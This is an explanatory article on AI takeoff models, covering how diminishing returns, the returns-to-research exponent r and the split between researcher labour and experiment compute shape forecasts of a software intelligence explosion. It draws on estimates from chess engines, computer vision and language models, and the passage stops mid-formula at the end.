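# Diminishing returns to AI research and the role of capability jumps in takeoff models

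## What do diminishing returns and capability jumps mean in a takeoff model?

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A takeoff model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about research, computing power and the difficulty of finding new ideas into a path of AI progress over that period. Forecasts of takeoff speed vary widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI might plausibly pass from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives a milder forecast. It estimates that, once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates will happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress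 will.

The argument behind such forecasts goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion need not follow, because ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or some scarce input may limit the machines' progress.

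### From better software to more researchers and back

AI progress comes from more computing power, or "compute", and better software. GPT-3, which was essentially a larger GPT-2, is an example of progress from compute. In this literature, "software" means everything except compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, later fine-tuning, and "scaffolding", the ordinary programs that let a model use tools or work through a task in steps. ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 to conversation, is an example of software progress.

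Effective compute joins the two sources in one number: physical compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that yardstick, one chip in 2026 supplies as much effective compute as 700 identical chips did in 2019. (The term is not quite standard. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply by running AI models.)

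Today people do most of the work of improving AI software. If AI systems took over all of it, better software would improve products and also let the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster or more capable ones, which would improve the software further. There would be many of these researchers from the start. Forethought estimates that a developer with enough compute to train a leading model has enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards.

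Modellers usually study this loop with a fixed stock of chips. They don't expect the stock to stay fixed, but the assumption isolates the part of the process that needs no new factories or power stations and so could move fastest. If progress keeps accelerating without more chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

Diminishing returns counteract the speedup from adding AI researchers. Forethought illustrates this with a toy world in which each AI researcher writes one paper per month, and enough papers double the number of researchers that the chips can run. The first doubling takes two papers, which a single researcher writes in two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, two researchers need 3 months and then four researchers need 4.5. Progress fizzles out because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the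 second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months, and if the work keeps growing by half each time, every later doubling is quicker than the one before. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

### The law of motion

The usual equation for this contest comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research institute that measures trends in AI, applies it to software. Write S for the level of software and R for research effort. Then:

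growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, as in "5% a month", and the constant a sets the units. The argument depends on the two exponents.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets the penalty for working in parallel. Eight people finish a jigsaw puzzle sooner than four, but not in half the time, because they reach for the same pieces and wait for one another. Doubling research effort would double the pace of progress at λ = 1, but raises it by only about half at λ = 0.6, the value Forethought uses.

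The exponent β (beta) represents idea difficulty, or how much harder it becomes to improve software as the software gets better. Similarly, a new runner may cut a tenth off her five-kilometre time in a few weeks, but after years of training the same effort saves her only a few seconds. With β = 0.25, a team of unchanged size makes percentage gains about 16% more slowly each time the level of software doubles. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicate text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

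"Diminishing returns" can refer to either exponent. When λ is below 1, each additional unit of effort at a given moment yields less than the last. When β is above 0, the same effort yields less as the field advances. Neither condition alone determines whether AI that does AI research would speed up or slow down; answering that requires combining both exponents in one equation.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in step with the level of software: software twice as good supplies twice the effort. Putting S in place of R gives:

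growth rate of S = constant × S^λ × S^(−β) = constant × S^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. When λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and when they are equal, software grows at a steady percentage rate. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the threshold for accelerating growth is r = 1. In the toy example of papers, where researchers never get in each other's way, r is about 0.6 if the work required triples with each doubling of software, and about 1.7 if it grows by half.

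### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

The derivation so far treats thinking as the only input to research. AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for runaway progress if software gains do little to reduce that need. Similarly, extra bakers in a bakery with one oven can plan better and waste fewer loaves, but they can't bake more trays at once.

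Forethought therefore builds research effort out of two ingredients, cognitive labour L and experiment compute C:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

Here α (alpha) is the share of progress owed to cognitive labour. In the loop, L grows in step with S while C stays where it is, so the growth rate of software becomes proportional to S^(λα − β), and the returns to research become:

r = λα/β

Forethought's central guesses are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. Without α, r would be 2.4. The formula also assumes that labour can always partly substitute for experiments, so extra labour always speeds up progress, though the gains shrink. If each unit of progress instead required a minimum number of experiments, extra researchers would at some point add nothing, and no constant α could describe that.

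Papers use different symbols. Epoch AI writes A for software and E for effort, and defines r as λ/β, which is equivalent to setting α to 1. Forethought's later paper writes r_cog for λα/β. Cunningham and colleagues don't use r for the threshold in their basic model. They use the percentage by which the yearly addition to software rises when software rises by 1%, and they find self-sustaining acceleration when this percentage exceeds 1%. In the notation above, it equals (1 − β) + λα, which is greater than 1 exactly when λα is greater than β, so the test is the same as r > 1. From here on, r means the returns to research, with α included wherever experiment compute is fixed.

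### What different values of r imply

The law also implies that each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Since β equals λα/r, this factor depends only on λα and r. The table uses Forethought's central value of λα = 0.3 and assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| r | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time until the equation gives infinity |
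|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | about 15% longer | 20 months | never |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | the same | 10 months | never |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | about 3% shorter | 8.6 months | 29 months |
| 2.4 | 0.125 | about 11% shorter | 6.2 months | 9 months |

The rows differ less at first than the terms "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. At r = 0.6 progress slows from the first month, yet software still doubles about seven times in the first year. At r = 1.2 progress accelerates, but its pace doubles only after software has doubled twenty times, a millionfold improvement. Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly the pace changes also depends on λα. Papers can therefore show different rates of change for the same r. Forethought's earlier report leaves the parallel-work penalty out of its illustration, where each doubling at r = 0.7 takes 35% longer than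 the last. With λα = 0.3, each doubling takes about 9% longer.

The speed at which the loop starts depends on how much research labour arrives when AI takes over research, and in what form, rather than on r. Forethought considers a case in which 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. In the simple model, the thirtyfold increase in number multiplies the pace of software progress by only 2.8, because parallel workers duplicate one another's efforts. The thirtyfold increase in thinking speed doesn't add to this duplication and multiplies the pace by 5.5. Together they give a factor of about 15. Forethought's simulations use a more cautious central value of 8, after weighing surveys of researchers and other evidence. A takeoff could therefore begin with a large increase in speed even if r is below 1.

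The last column of the table shows why some writers speak of a singularity. At r = 1.2, the doublings take 1 month, then 0.97, then 0.93, and they keep getting shorter. Infinitely many of these intervals add up to a finite total of about 29 months, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. In the model, software therefore reaches infinity on a particular date. The same happens for any constant r above 1.

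No real software could improve infinitely in a finite time. A fixed set of chips performs a finite number of operations per second, so there must be some best use of them, the effective limit, beyond which no discovery helps. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, researchers can double its efficiency only once. So r has to fall to zero before software reaches the limit, and progress slows well before the date when the equation predicts it would become infinite. That prediction is best read as a sign that the equation, which holds its exponents constant, has left the range where it applies. The equation can still be used to work out whether progress would accelerate for a while, though the answer may change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth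 spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of model development until the parts it doesn't help with hold back the whole.

They also caution that S measures skill at AI research, which drives the loop. If software gains added less and less to other abilities, for example because data on them was scarce, research skill could accelerate without AI's usefulness to the wider economy accelerating to match.

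The law doesn't account for the time developers need to train each new generation of models, which can be months. Because of this delay, some of the gains in efficiency have to go towards shorter training runs instead of better models. Forethought tried a version in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The acceleration became more gradual, but the probabilities in the overall forecast changed by only a percentage point or two.

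### Three meanings of "jump"

Everything above describes smooth growth. Discussions of takeoff nevertheless return again and again to jumps, and writers use the word for quite different things.

A qualitative capability gain makes an AI researcher better, rather than cheaper, faster or more numerous. According to Forethought, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly offered similar abilities to GPT-3.5 at lower cost, whereas GPT-4 offered greater abilities. Capability gains need not be sudden. The law's definition of S covers them. Forethought says that software has doubled whenever an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would, so an AI researcher with better judgement counts as some number of extra copies. If developers get such gains on top of cost savings, a given amount of research produces more doublings of S, and r is higher than efficiency figures alone would imply.

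That bookkeeping works only if enough copies of a weaker researcher can match a better one. Tadepalli doubts this. He finds it implausible that, as the standard law implies, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model has separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. On his view, a single r cannot describe a loop with two requirements, so putting a figure on capability gains would not solve the problem.

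A large single advance is one innovation that raises efficiency or capability far more than the usual step does. The standard example is the transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are based. In the law, such an advance raises S without changing r. If a single idea made software ten times better overnight, with λα = 0.3 and r = 0.6, progress would then be about 37% slower than before, because further improvements would be harder to find and the extra research labour would be too small to compensate. At r = 2.4, progress would be about 50% faster. A single advance that leaves r unchanged therefore cannot turn a fizzle into an explosion. A new design might do so if it also made many new, easy improvements possible, because that would temporarily lower β and raise r.

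Large advances also make it harder to estimate r from historical data. If much of a field's progress came from a few big discoveries, an r calculated from a short stretch of years will depend on whether one of them fell within it. Forethought says that its model follows smooth trends and leaves out both radical new paradigms and the possibility that the current one stops yielding progress, so it understates the chance of extreme outcomes in either direction. However, the basic case for a software intelligence explosion does not rest on big discoveries. Forethought's earlier report derives it from incremental improvements that feed back into research.

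A capability milestone is a stage that a modeller names to divide up takeoff. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for instance, gives forecasts for an "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Progress from one milestone to the next can be entirely gradual, even if the names suggest a leap, and naming a milestone has no effect on r.

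The choice of milestone still matters to the calculation. Research effort rises in step with software only when AI does all the research, so the derivation of r = λα/β begins at full automation. Forethought notes that "full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million far better ones, and that definitions could range from a tenfold increase in cognitive labour to a 100,000-fold increase. A modeller who picks a demanding definition dates full automation later, after less capable AI systems have already found many of the easy improvements. The initial speed-up is then larger and r is lower from then on, even though the history of AI may be identical under either definition.

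## How is the exponent estimated from past progress and research effort?

No developer has yet fully automated its research with AI, so researchers can't measure r directly from the feedback loop. Instead, they estimate it from fields in which people did the research. Human and AI effort enter the law of motion in the same way, and Forethought regards full automation as a special case of that law. So if software doubled more often than research effort did when people supplied the effort, it should also do so when AI systems supply it.

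### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method starts from the law of motion:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Suppose that software has improved by a steady percentage every year and that research effort has grown by a different steady percentage. Call the two rates g_S and g_R. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. Growing effort pushes R^λ up at the rate λ × g_R, while better software pushes S^(−β) down at the rate β × g_S. The two cancel only if

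λ × g_R = β × g_S

and dividing both sides by β × g_R gives

r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

The constant a has dropped out, so its value isn't needed. The definition of r uses cumulative effort, but yearly effort gives the same result if it grows at a steady rate, because the running total eventually grows at that rate too.

Researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, so the ratio estimates λ/β. For a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips, that estimate needs to be multiplied by α, the share of progress due to cognitive labour.

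Forethought works through an example for algorithms in general, most of which have nothing to do with AI. On problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient per year. For effort, Forethought uses rough stand-ins. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs in the United States rose about 12-fold, and degrees in computer science rose 20- to 25-fold, which comes to around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives r = 4. Counting doublings gives nearly the same answer. At 28% a year software doubles every 2.8 years, at 7% a year effort doubles every 10.2 years, and so software doubles about 3.6 times for each doubling of effort. (The difference from 4 arises because yearly percentages compound.)

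Forethought rightly puts little trust in this figure. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and rates of improvement vary enormously around the median. Nearly half of algorithm classes barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. With the same 7% growth in effort, r would be near 0 for the first group and above 10 for the second.

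Even an exact estimate of the ratio r = λ/β would leave the individual values of λ and β unknown. For example, r is 1.2 when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and also when λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25. We therefore can't tell from the ratio alone how quickly a loop's pace would change.

### Chess, the best-documented case

The simple ratio can be badly wrong when growth isn't yet steady. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found a clear example in the history of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024.

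Stockfish's developers estimate how many points each new version adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent increases in the program's computing time, counting about 99 points as one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

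Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the law to the whole history, using 255 data points on efficiency and a daily record of testing. They obtained λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which give r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio pointed to rapid acceleration, but the fitted estimate suggests that progress would probably slow down, although the standard error is large enough that r could still be a little above 1.

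The two answers differ because the simple ratio is reliable only when growth is steady or λ is fairly large. With the fitted exponents, testing that grows by 23% a year can support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, but Stockfish improved nearly three times as fast. Under the law, a young field can grow this fast for a while because easy gains are still available, and with λ as low as 0.39, growth takes a decade or more to settle. The ratio of growth rates over such a decade therefore reflects a temporary burst rather than the long-run rate. A large jump in efficiency in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, also raised the average. Erdil and colleagues chose a statistical model that allows for rare jumps of this kind.

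Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than any other because its data are the best, and calls it weak evidence against runaway progress if AI research resembles work on chess engines. Forethought considers chess less relevant to leading AI systems than image recognition. Both positions are reasonable, but they support giving the estimate different weights, since chess has the best records and is one of the fields least like modern AI. The chess estimate also differs from the others in measuring effort by tests per day, which is closer to counting experiments than counting researchers.

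### One number per field

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of improvement for each field, covering between four and twenty-one years. They measured effort as the number of different people who had published on each subject, counted using OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Simple ratio | Fuller estimate of r |
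|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 19 months | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning on Atari games | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

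The ranges for the last four fields contain the middle 90% of the probability. The logic solvers in the fourth row, known as SAT solvers, search for a way to make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan under given constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

The researchers had only one measurement per field, so they used Bayesian statistics. They started with a wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it according to how well each value fitted the measurement. The middle 90% of the initial range ran from about 0.03 to 37. For computer vision, a single growth rate narrowed this 90% range to between 0.82 and 2.42.

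The range narrows a lot for an estimate based on one number, and much of that narrowing comes from an assumption. Erdil and colleagues chose a starting range in which steady growth in both software and effort was the typical outcome, and they warn that this choice has a significant effect. Their final estimates therefore stay fairly close to the simple ratios. In chess, the one case with enough data to check, the simple ratio was almost three times too high. If the ratio for computer vision were too high by the same factor, r would be about 0.5. There is no evidence of this, but a single average can't rule it out.

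The highest estimate in the table, for SAT solvers, also has the weakest support. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time, which nobody had measured, by combining the classic two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. For reinforcement learning, they compared progress on Atari games with the number of people who published on any kind of reinforcement learning.

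The separate estimates of λ and β are less believable than the estimates of their ratio, r. In all four fields the central estimate of λ is above 1, ranging from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, with no loss from people getting in one another's way. Erdil and colleagues argue that when software and effort rise together, it is still possible to estimate r from the data, even though λ and β can't be separated. That argument holds for steady growth, a condition that chess did not meet.

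### Two figures for vision, and two for language models

Forethought quotes 1.4 for computer vision, rounded from the 1.44 in the table, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. In 2025, two researchers at the institute behind the original estimate repeated it and got 1.26. They used the same statistical method and the same OpenAlex subject tags, but counted papers instead of authors because some researchers contribute more than others and publish more. Their estimate of r is probably lower because papers multiplied somewhat faster than authors, so the same technical progress took more doublings of effort. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

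The choice of how to measure progress can matter more. The 9-month doubling time for vision comes from a statistical model of how performance depends on computing power and data. OpenAI's simpler approach was to pick a fixed level of accuracy and track how much computing power developers needed to reach it. Forethought reports that this requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. The simple ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of vision authors doubled about every 13 months, since 13 divided by 9 is about 1.45. If the number of authors grew at the same rate over OpenAI's shorter period, using its 16-month doubling time lowers the ratio to about 0.8. The choice between two respectable measures of efficiency would then determine whether the ratio is above or below 1.

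For language models, the 2025 count of papers gives r = 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. This is higher than the estimates for vision and reinforcement learning that used the same count. It is also the most relevant of the three to takeoff, because language models are the systems most likely to take over AI research.

The same researchers also measured effort inside a single company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget. In continuously compounded terms, combined effort then grew at a rate of 1.15 a year, while the training efficiency of language models grew at 1.10, or about threefold a year. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gives an r of about 0.96. The estimate for the same technology is therefore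 1.89 or 0.96, depending on whose effort is counted, even before any correction for a fixed stock of chips.

Neither count is clearly right. OpenAI's staff and computing budget leave out what the company learned from outsiders. Papers on language leave out work in neighbouring fields, such as residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that made very deep networks easier to train, which language model developers adopted from computer vision. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count of effort in a new field can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Adding universities to the OpenAI figures would probably lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But many outside ideas may never work at the scale of the largest models, in which case the company's own resources are a better measure of effort.

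The measure of output for language models is also uncertain. Forethought gives an estimated doubling time of 8 months for their training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. For a given growth in effort, that range alone lets r vary by a factor of almost three. An average over that whole period would also miss a recent change of pace, such as a possible speed-up from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

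### How Forethought arrives at a range of 1 to 4

Forethought combined such estimates into a best guess that r is currently between about 1 and 4. It started from estimates for computer vision and noted that a preliminary Epoch analysis found r to be as high or higher for language models. It then adjusted upward twice, each time by up to a factor of two. The first adjustment accounts for improvements that multiply the gains from better training (fine-tuning, scaffolding, and methods that let a model think more quickly). The second accounts for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't capture.

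Applied in full, these adjustments would raise the estimate from 1.4 to 5.6, so the range of 1 to 4 reflects judgement and some caution as well as arithmetic. The first adjustment also calls for caution. Forethought cites an analysis in which single post-training techniques often improved performance on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, but a one-time gain doesn't change r. Doubling r would require such gains to keep arriving fast enough to double the overall growth rate, without any extra growth in research effort. If the original headcount left out the people who invented these techniques, the denominator of r also needs to change.

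Forethought then halves both ends of its range, to 0.5 and 2, because the stock of chips for experiments would be fixed. This has the same effect as setting α to 0.5. The threshold falls well inside the new range, and the 1.2 estimate from Forethought's later work is near the middle.

Forethought's estimate is for the present, but r will matter most at the time of full automation. Since r must fall as software approaches its effective limit, Forethought argues that an explosion is more likely the sooner full automation arrives. This is hard to check because detecting a gradual fall in r takes more data than estimating a constant r, and a decade of good records for the chess engine Stockfish was only just enough to estimate a constant.

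Forethought offers indirect support for treating r as roughly constant over long periods. In many industries, a product's cost falls by a similar proportion each time cumulative production doubles, and this pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. These "experience curves" are based on production rather than research, so they show only that a similar law can hold for a long time.

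### Why software looks better than the wider economy

Economists applied the law to much slower-moving subjects before anyone applied it to AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied the US economy as a whole, along with fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Assuming λ = 1, they estimated β at about 3.1 for the whole economy, which gives an r of about 0.32.

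Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity rose by 1.41% a year while research effort rose by 5.15%, and the simple ratio of these growth rates gives r = 0.27. Erdil and colleagues got a similar result, about 0.25, when they refitted the data with their own method. On these figures, doubling US research effort raises productivity by only about a fifth in the long run.

Computer hardware is at the other extreme. Forethought cites earlier estimates by Tom Davidson, a co-author of its report, that r was about 7 for hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though these figures may be somewhat too high. Chip designers also found new ideas harder to come by as the field advanced, but the cost of computing halved five to seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, so r was still far above 1.

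Software falls between these two cases. In computer vision, efficiency and the number of researchers both roughly doubled every year, but in the US economy research effort grew almost four times as fast as productivity. Part of this contrast probably reflects real differences between the fields. A new algorithm can spread as soon as someone publishes the code, but an economy includes work like haircuts and house-building, which research changes slowly.

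Part of the difference between r for the whole economy and r for software comes from the choice of units. Economy-wide productivity measures how much people can produce from given labour and capital, while software efficiency measures how little computing power a program needs for a set task. There is no reason to treat a doubling of one as equivalent to a doubling of the other. Measuring software by the square of its efficiency would count each doubling as two and so double r, without any change to the programs. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether to put a series, its logarithm or its exponential into the law. For the loop, however, theory requires S to be proportional to the amount of research labour that the chips can supply.

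### From cheaper training to more AI researchers

Most of the AI estimates use a different quantity from the one in the law. The vision figure measures training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to produce a model of a given quality. Halving the computing power needed to train a model doesn't by itself let a developer run twice as many copies afterwards. The Atari figure is further removed, since it measures how much practice a program needs to learn a game. Epoch AI concedes that neither figure exactly matches the quantity in the law, and that r = 1 therefore isn't always a meaningful threshold for its estimates.

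Forethought accepts the point and gives two replies. The first is that the efficiency of running models has improved at a broadly similar rate to the efficiency of training them. OpenAI's vision data support this. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing power needed to run an image-recognition system at constant quality fell 18-fold, a doubling of efficiency every 15 months, close to the 16 months for training. For language models, an informal analysis of prices found that the cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, so Forethought settles on an efficiency doubling time of about six months for both training and running.

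The other reply is that developers can use savings in training to build a larger and more capable model, which may help research more than extra copies would. The estimate then depends on how much research gains from better researchers compared with more of them, which the efficiency data don't measure.

### Did effort cause the progress?

The growth rates of any two rising series can be divided, even if neither series affects the other. Erdil and colleagues therefore compared the fitted law with a version in which λ = 0, meaning effort has no influence, to test whether measured research effort helps explain progress.

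For the US economy, the test could not reject λ = 0 (p = 0.13). Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together (correlation 0.974) that the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove US productivity must have other reasons for believing it. If λ really were 0, then r = 0.25 would describe a coincidence between two trends.

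The evidence is stronger for chess. If testing had no effect on the program's progress, a link as strong as the one in the data would turn up only about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues still call this evidence weaker than they would like, because effort may respond to progress. Volunteers may run more tests when a new idea looks promising, and the statistical test can't distinguish this from testing that leads to new ideas. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding an outside event that changed effort for reasons unrelated to progress, but the researchers found no suitable one.

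For vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, there is only a single average growth rate, so nothing can be tested. Bloom and colleagues had a related difficulty with the falling price of artificial light. Progress came from better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they dropped the case because they could not assemble one series that covered all the relevant research. In AI, an obvious candidate for the missing input is the computing power available for experiments, which grew along with the number of researchers.

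## Did more researchers or more compute drive the measured progress?

AI companies hired more researchers nearly every year and also gave them far more chips for experiments, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how much each contributed to progress in AI software. This matters because a takeoff driven by software alone would multiply the researchers but not the chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that rising compute may have driven or enabled some of the gains counted as software progress in estimates of r. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical figures suggest.

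Compute distorts the estimate in two ways. If α is labour's share of research effort, effort grows at the rate α × g_L + (1 − α) × g_C, where g_L and g_C are the growth rates of labour and experiment compute. A count of researchers leaves out the compute. If compute grew faster than the workforce, effort grew faster than the count shows, and g_S / g_R comes out too high. The loop then adds labour without adding compute, so the result still needs multiplying by α. Both corrections together give:

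r = α × g_S / (α × g_L + (1 − α) × g_C)

Changing α, labour's share, can turn a forecast of accelerating progress into one of slowing progress. For simplicity, Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their illustration. They average estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. If α is instead one third, the same λ and β make each doubling take about 46% longer than the last.

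### Greenblatt's figures for language models

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to work out what drove progress in language models. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 3 to 4 each year, while the hardware available for research grew about fourfold.

His figure for labour is lower than a headcount would suggest. The number of people working on language models roughly tripled each year, but he thought their average quality fell, so he counted the workforce as only doubling. He then applied an exponent of 0.7 to account for the penalty from working in parallel. Since 2^0.7 is about 1.6, the growing workforce was equivalent to a fixed workforce becoming 1.6 times faster each year.

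Greenblatt based the shares for compute and labour on guesses and some poll questions about how researchers would cope with less compute. He estimated that a tenfold cut in compute would make them about 2.5 times slower. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, compute gets an exponent of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour.

The rest is arithmetic. In continuously compounded terms, software grew at 1.25 a year (taking the middle value of 3.5-fold), labour at 0.47 and hardware at 1.39. Research effort therefore grew at 0.6 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.84. Dividing 1.25 by 0.84 gives 1.5, and multiplying by labour's share of 0.6 gives r = 0.9. (Greenblatt's own first calculation pointed to acceleration. A reader noticed that its result depended on measuring growth over a year rather than some other period, and Greenblatt accepted the correction.)

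The table shows how r changes with labour's share if the growth rates of labour and hardware stay as he estimated them.

| Labour's share of research effort | r if software improves 3-fold a year | r at 3.5-fold | r at 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 (Greenblatt's guess) | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.35 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
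| 1 | 2.34 | 2.67 | 2.95 |

Progress accelerates only if labour's share is above about 60% to 69%, depending on how fast software improves. Greenblatt's guess is at the edge of this range, so a small change to it could change whether progress accelerates. With software improving 3.5-fold a year, r would be 1.17 if a tenfold cut in compute only halved the researchers' speed, and 0.72 if it made them three times slower. Few people have experienced such a cut, so the poll answers are weak evidence for choosing between those values.

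The table also assumes that doubling training efficiency roughly doubles the research labour the same chips can supply. Greenblatt later thought the gain was probably closer to two doublings of labour, because a more efficient developer can also train a more capable model. That would double every number in the table.

### What budgets suggest

Researchers can estimate labour's share from company budgets instead of a poll. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made the 2025 estimates of r for vision and language models, used OpenAI's 2024 spending of about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which puts compute at 59% of the total. Compute's share rose to about 75% when they counted only research staff, included their equity and used a broader definition of research. They settled on two-thirds for compute and one-third for labour. With a fixed stock of chips, this lowers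 their estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 if research effort is measured by papers, and from 0.96 to 0.32 if it is measured by OpenAI's staff and compute.

A budget share approximates α well only if a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Skilled AI researchers are scarce. If OpenAI already hires good people as fast as it can find and train them, another researcher may be worth much more to it than their salary, in which case the budget understates labour's share. A shortage of chips would make the budget overstate it.

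Labour's share matters even more under more recent growth rates. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, experiment compute and training efficiency each grow about threefold a year. Equal rates reduce the formula above to r = α. Labour's share can't exceed 1, so on these figures progress could not accelerate, and it would keep a steady pace only if the share were exactly 1. But they also cite an estimate that software as a whole, including improvements made after the main training run, becomes ten times more efficient each year. That figure would make r about 2.1 times labour's share, so a share of just under half would be enough to keep progress steady.

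### Software and hardware at the same pace

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the chess and vision estimates, pointed out that AI software has improved at close to the rate of hardware, both before and after deep learning came to dominate the field, and that other kinds of software have too. This pattern seems to favour compute, but he took it as evidence that research needs both researchers and compute. If every new idea has to pass a test that takes a lot of compute, software can't improve much faster than the hardware used to test it.

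Other explanations also fit the pattern. A surge of investment could pay for more researchers and more chips at once, and algorithms that work only at large scale would appear when the hardware to run them became available. As Forethought's Tom Davidson noted in the same exchange, it is very hard to tell whether compute or researchers drove progress when both rise together.

The examples in the previous section offer mixed support. Linear programming efficiency took about three times as long to double as hardware did under Moore's law. The estimated progress in SAT solvers matched Moore's law, but this is weak evidence because the estimate used Moore's law as an input.

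### What a hundred times more labour buys

All the calculations so far hold labour's share constant. That is a strong assumption for a takeoff, because labour would become abundant while compute stayed the same. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker.

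The usual formula for research effort with a constant σ, if labour and compute carry equal weight, is:

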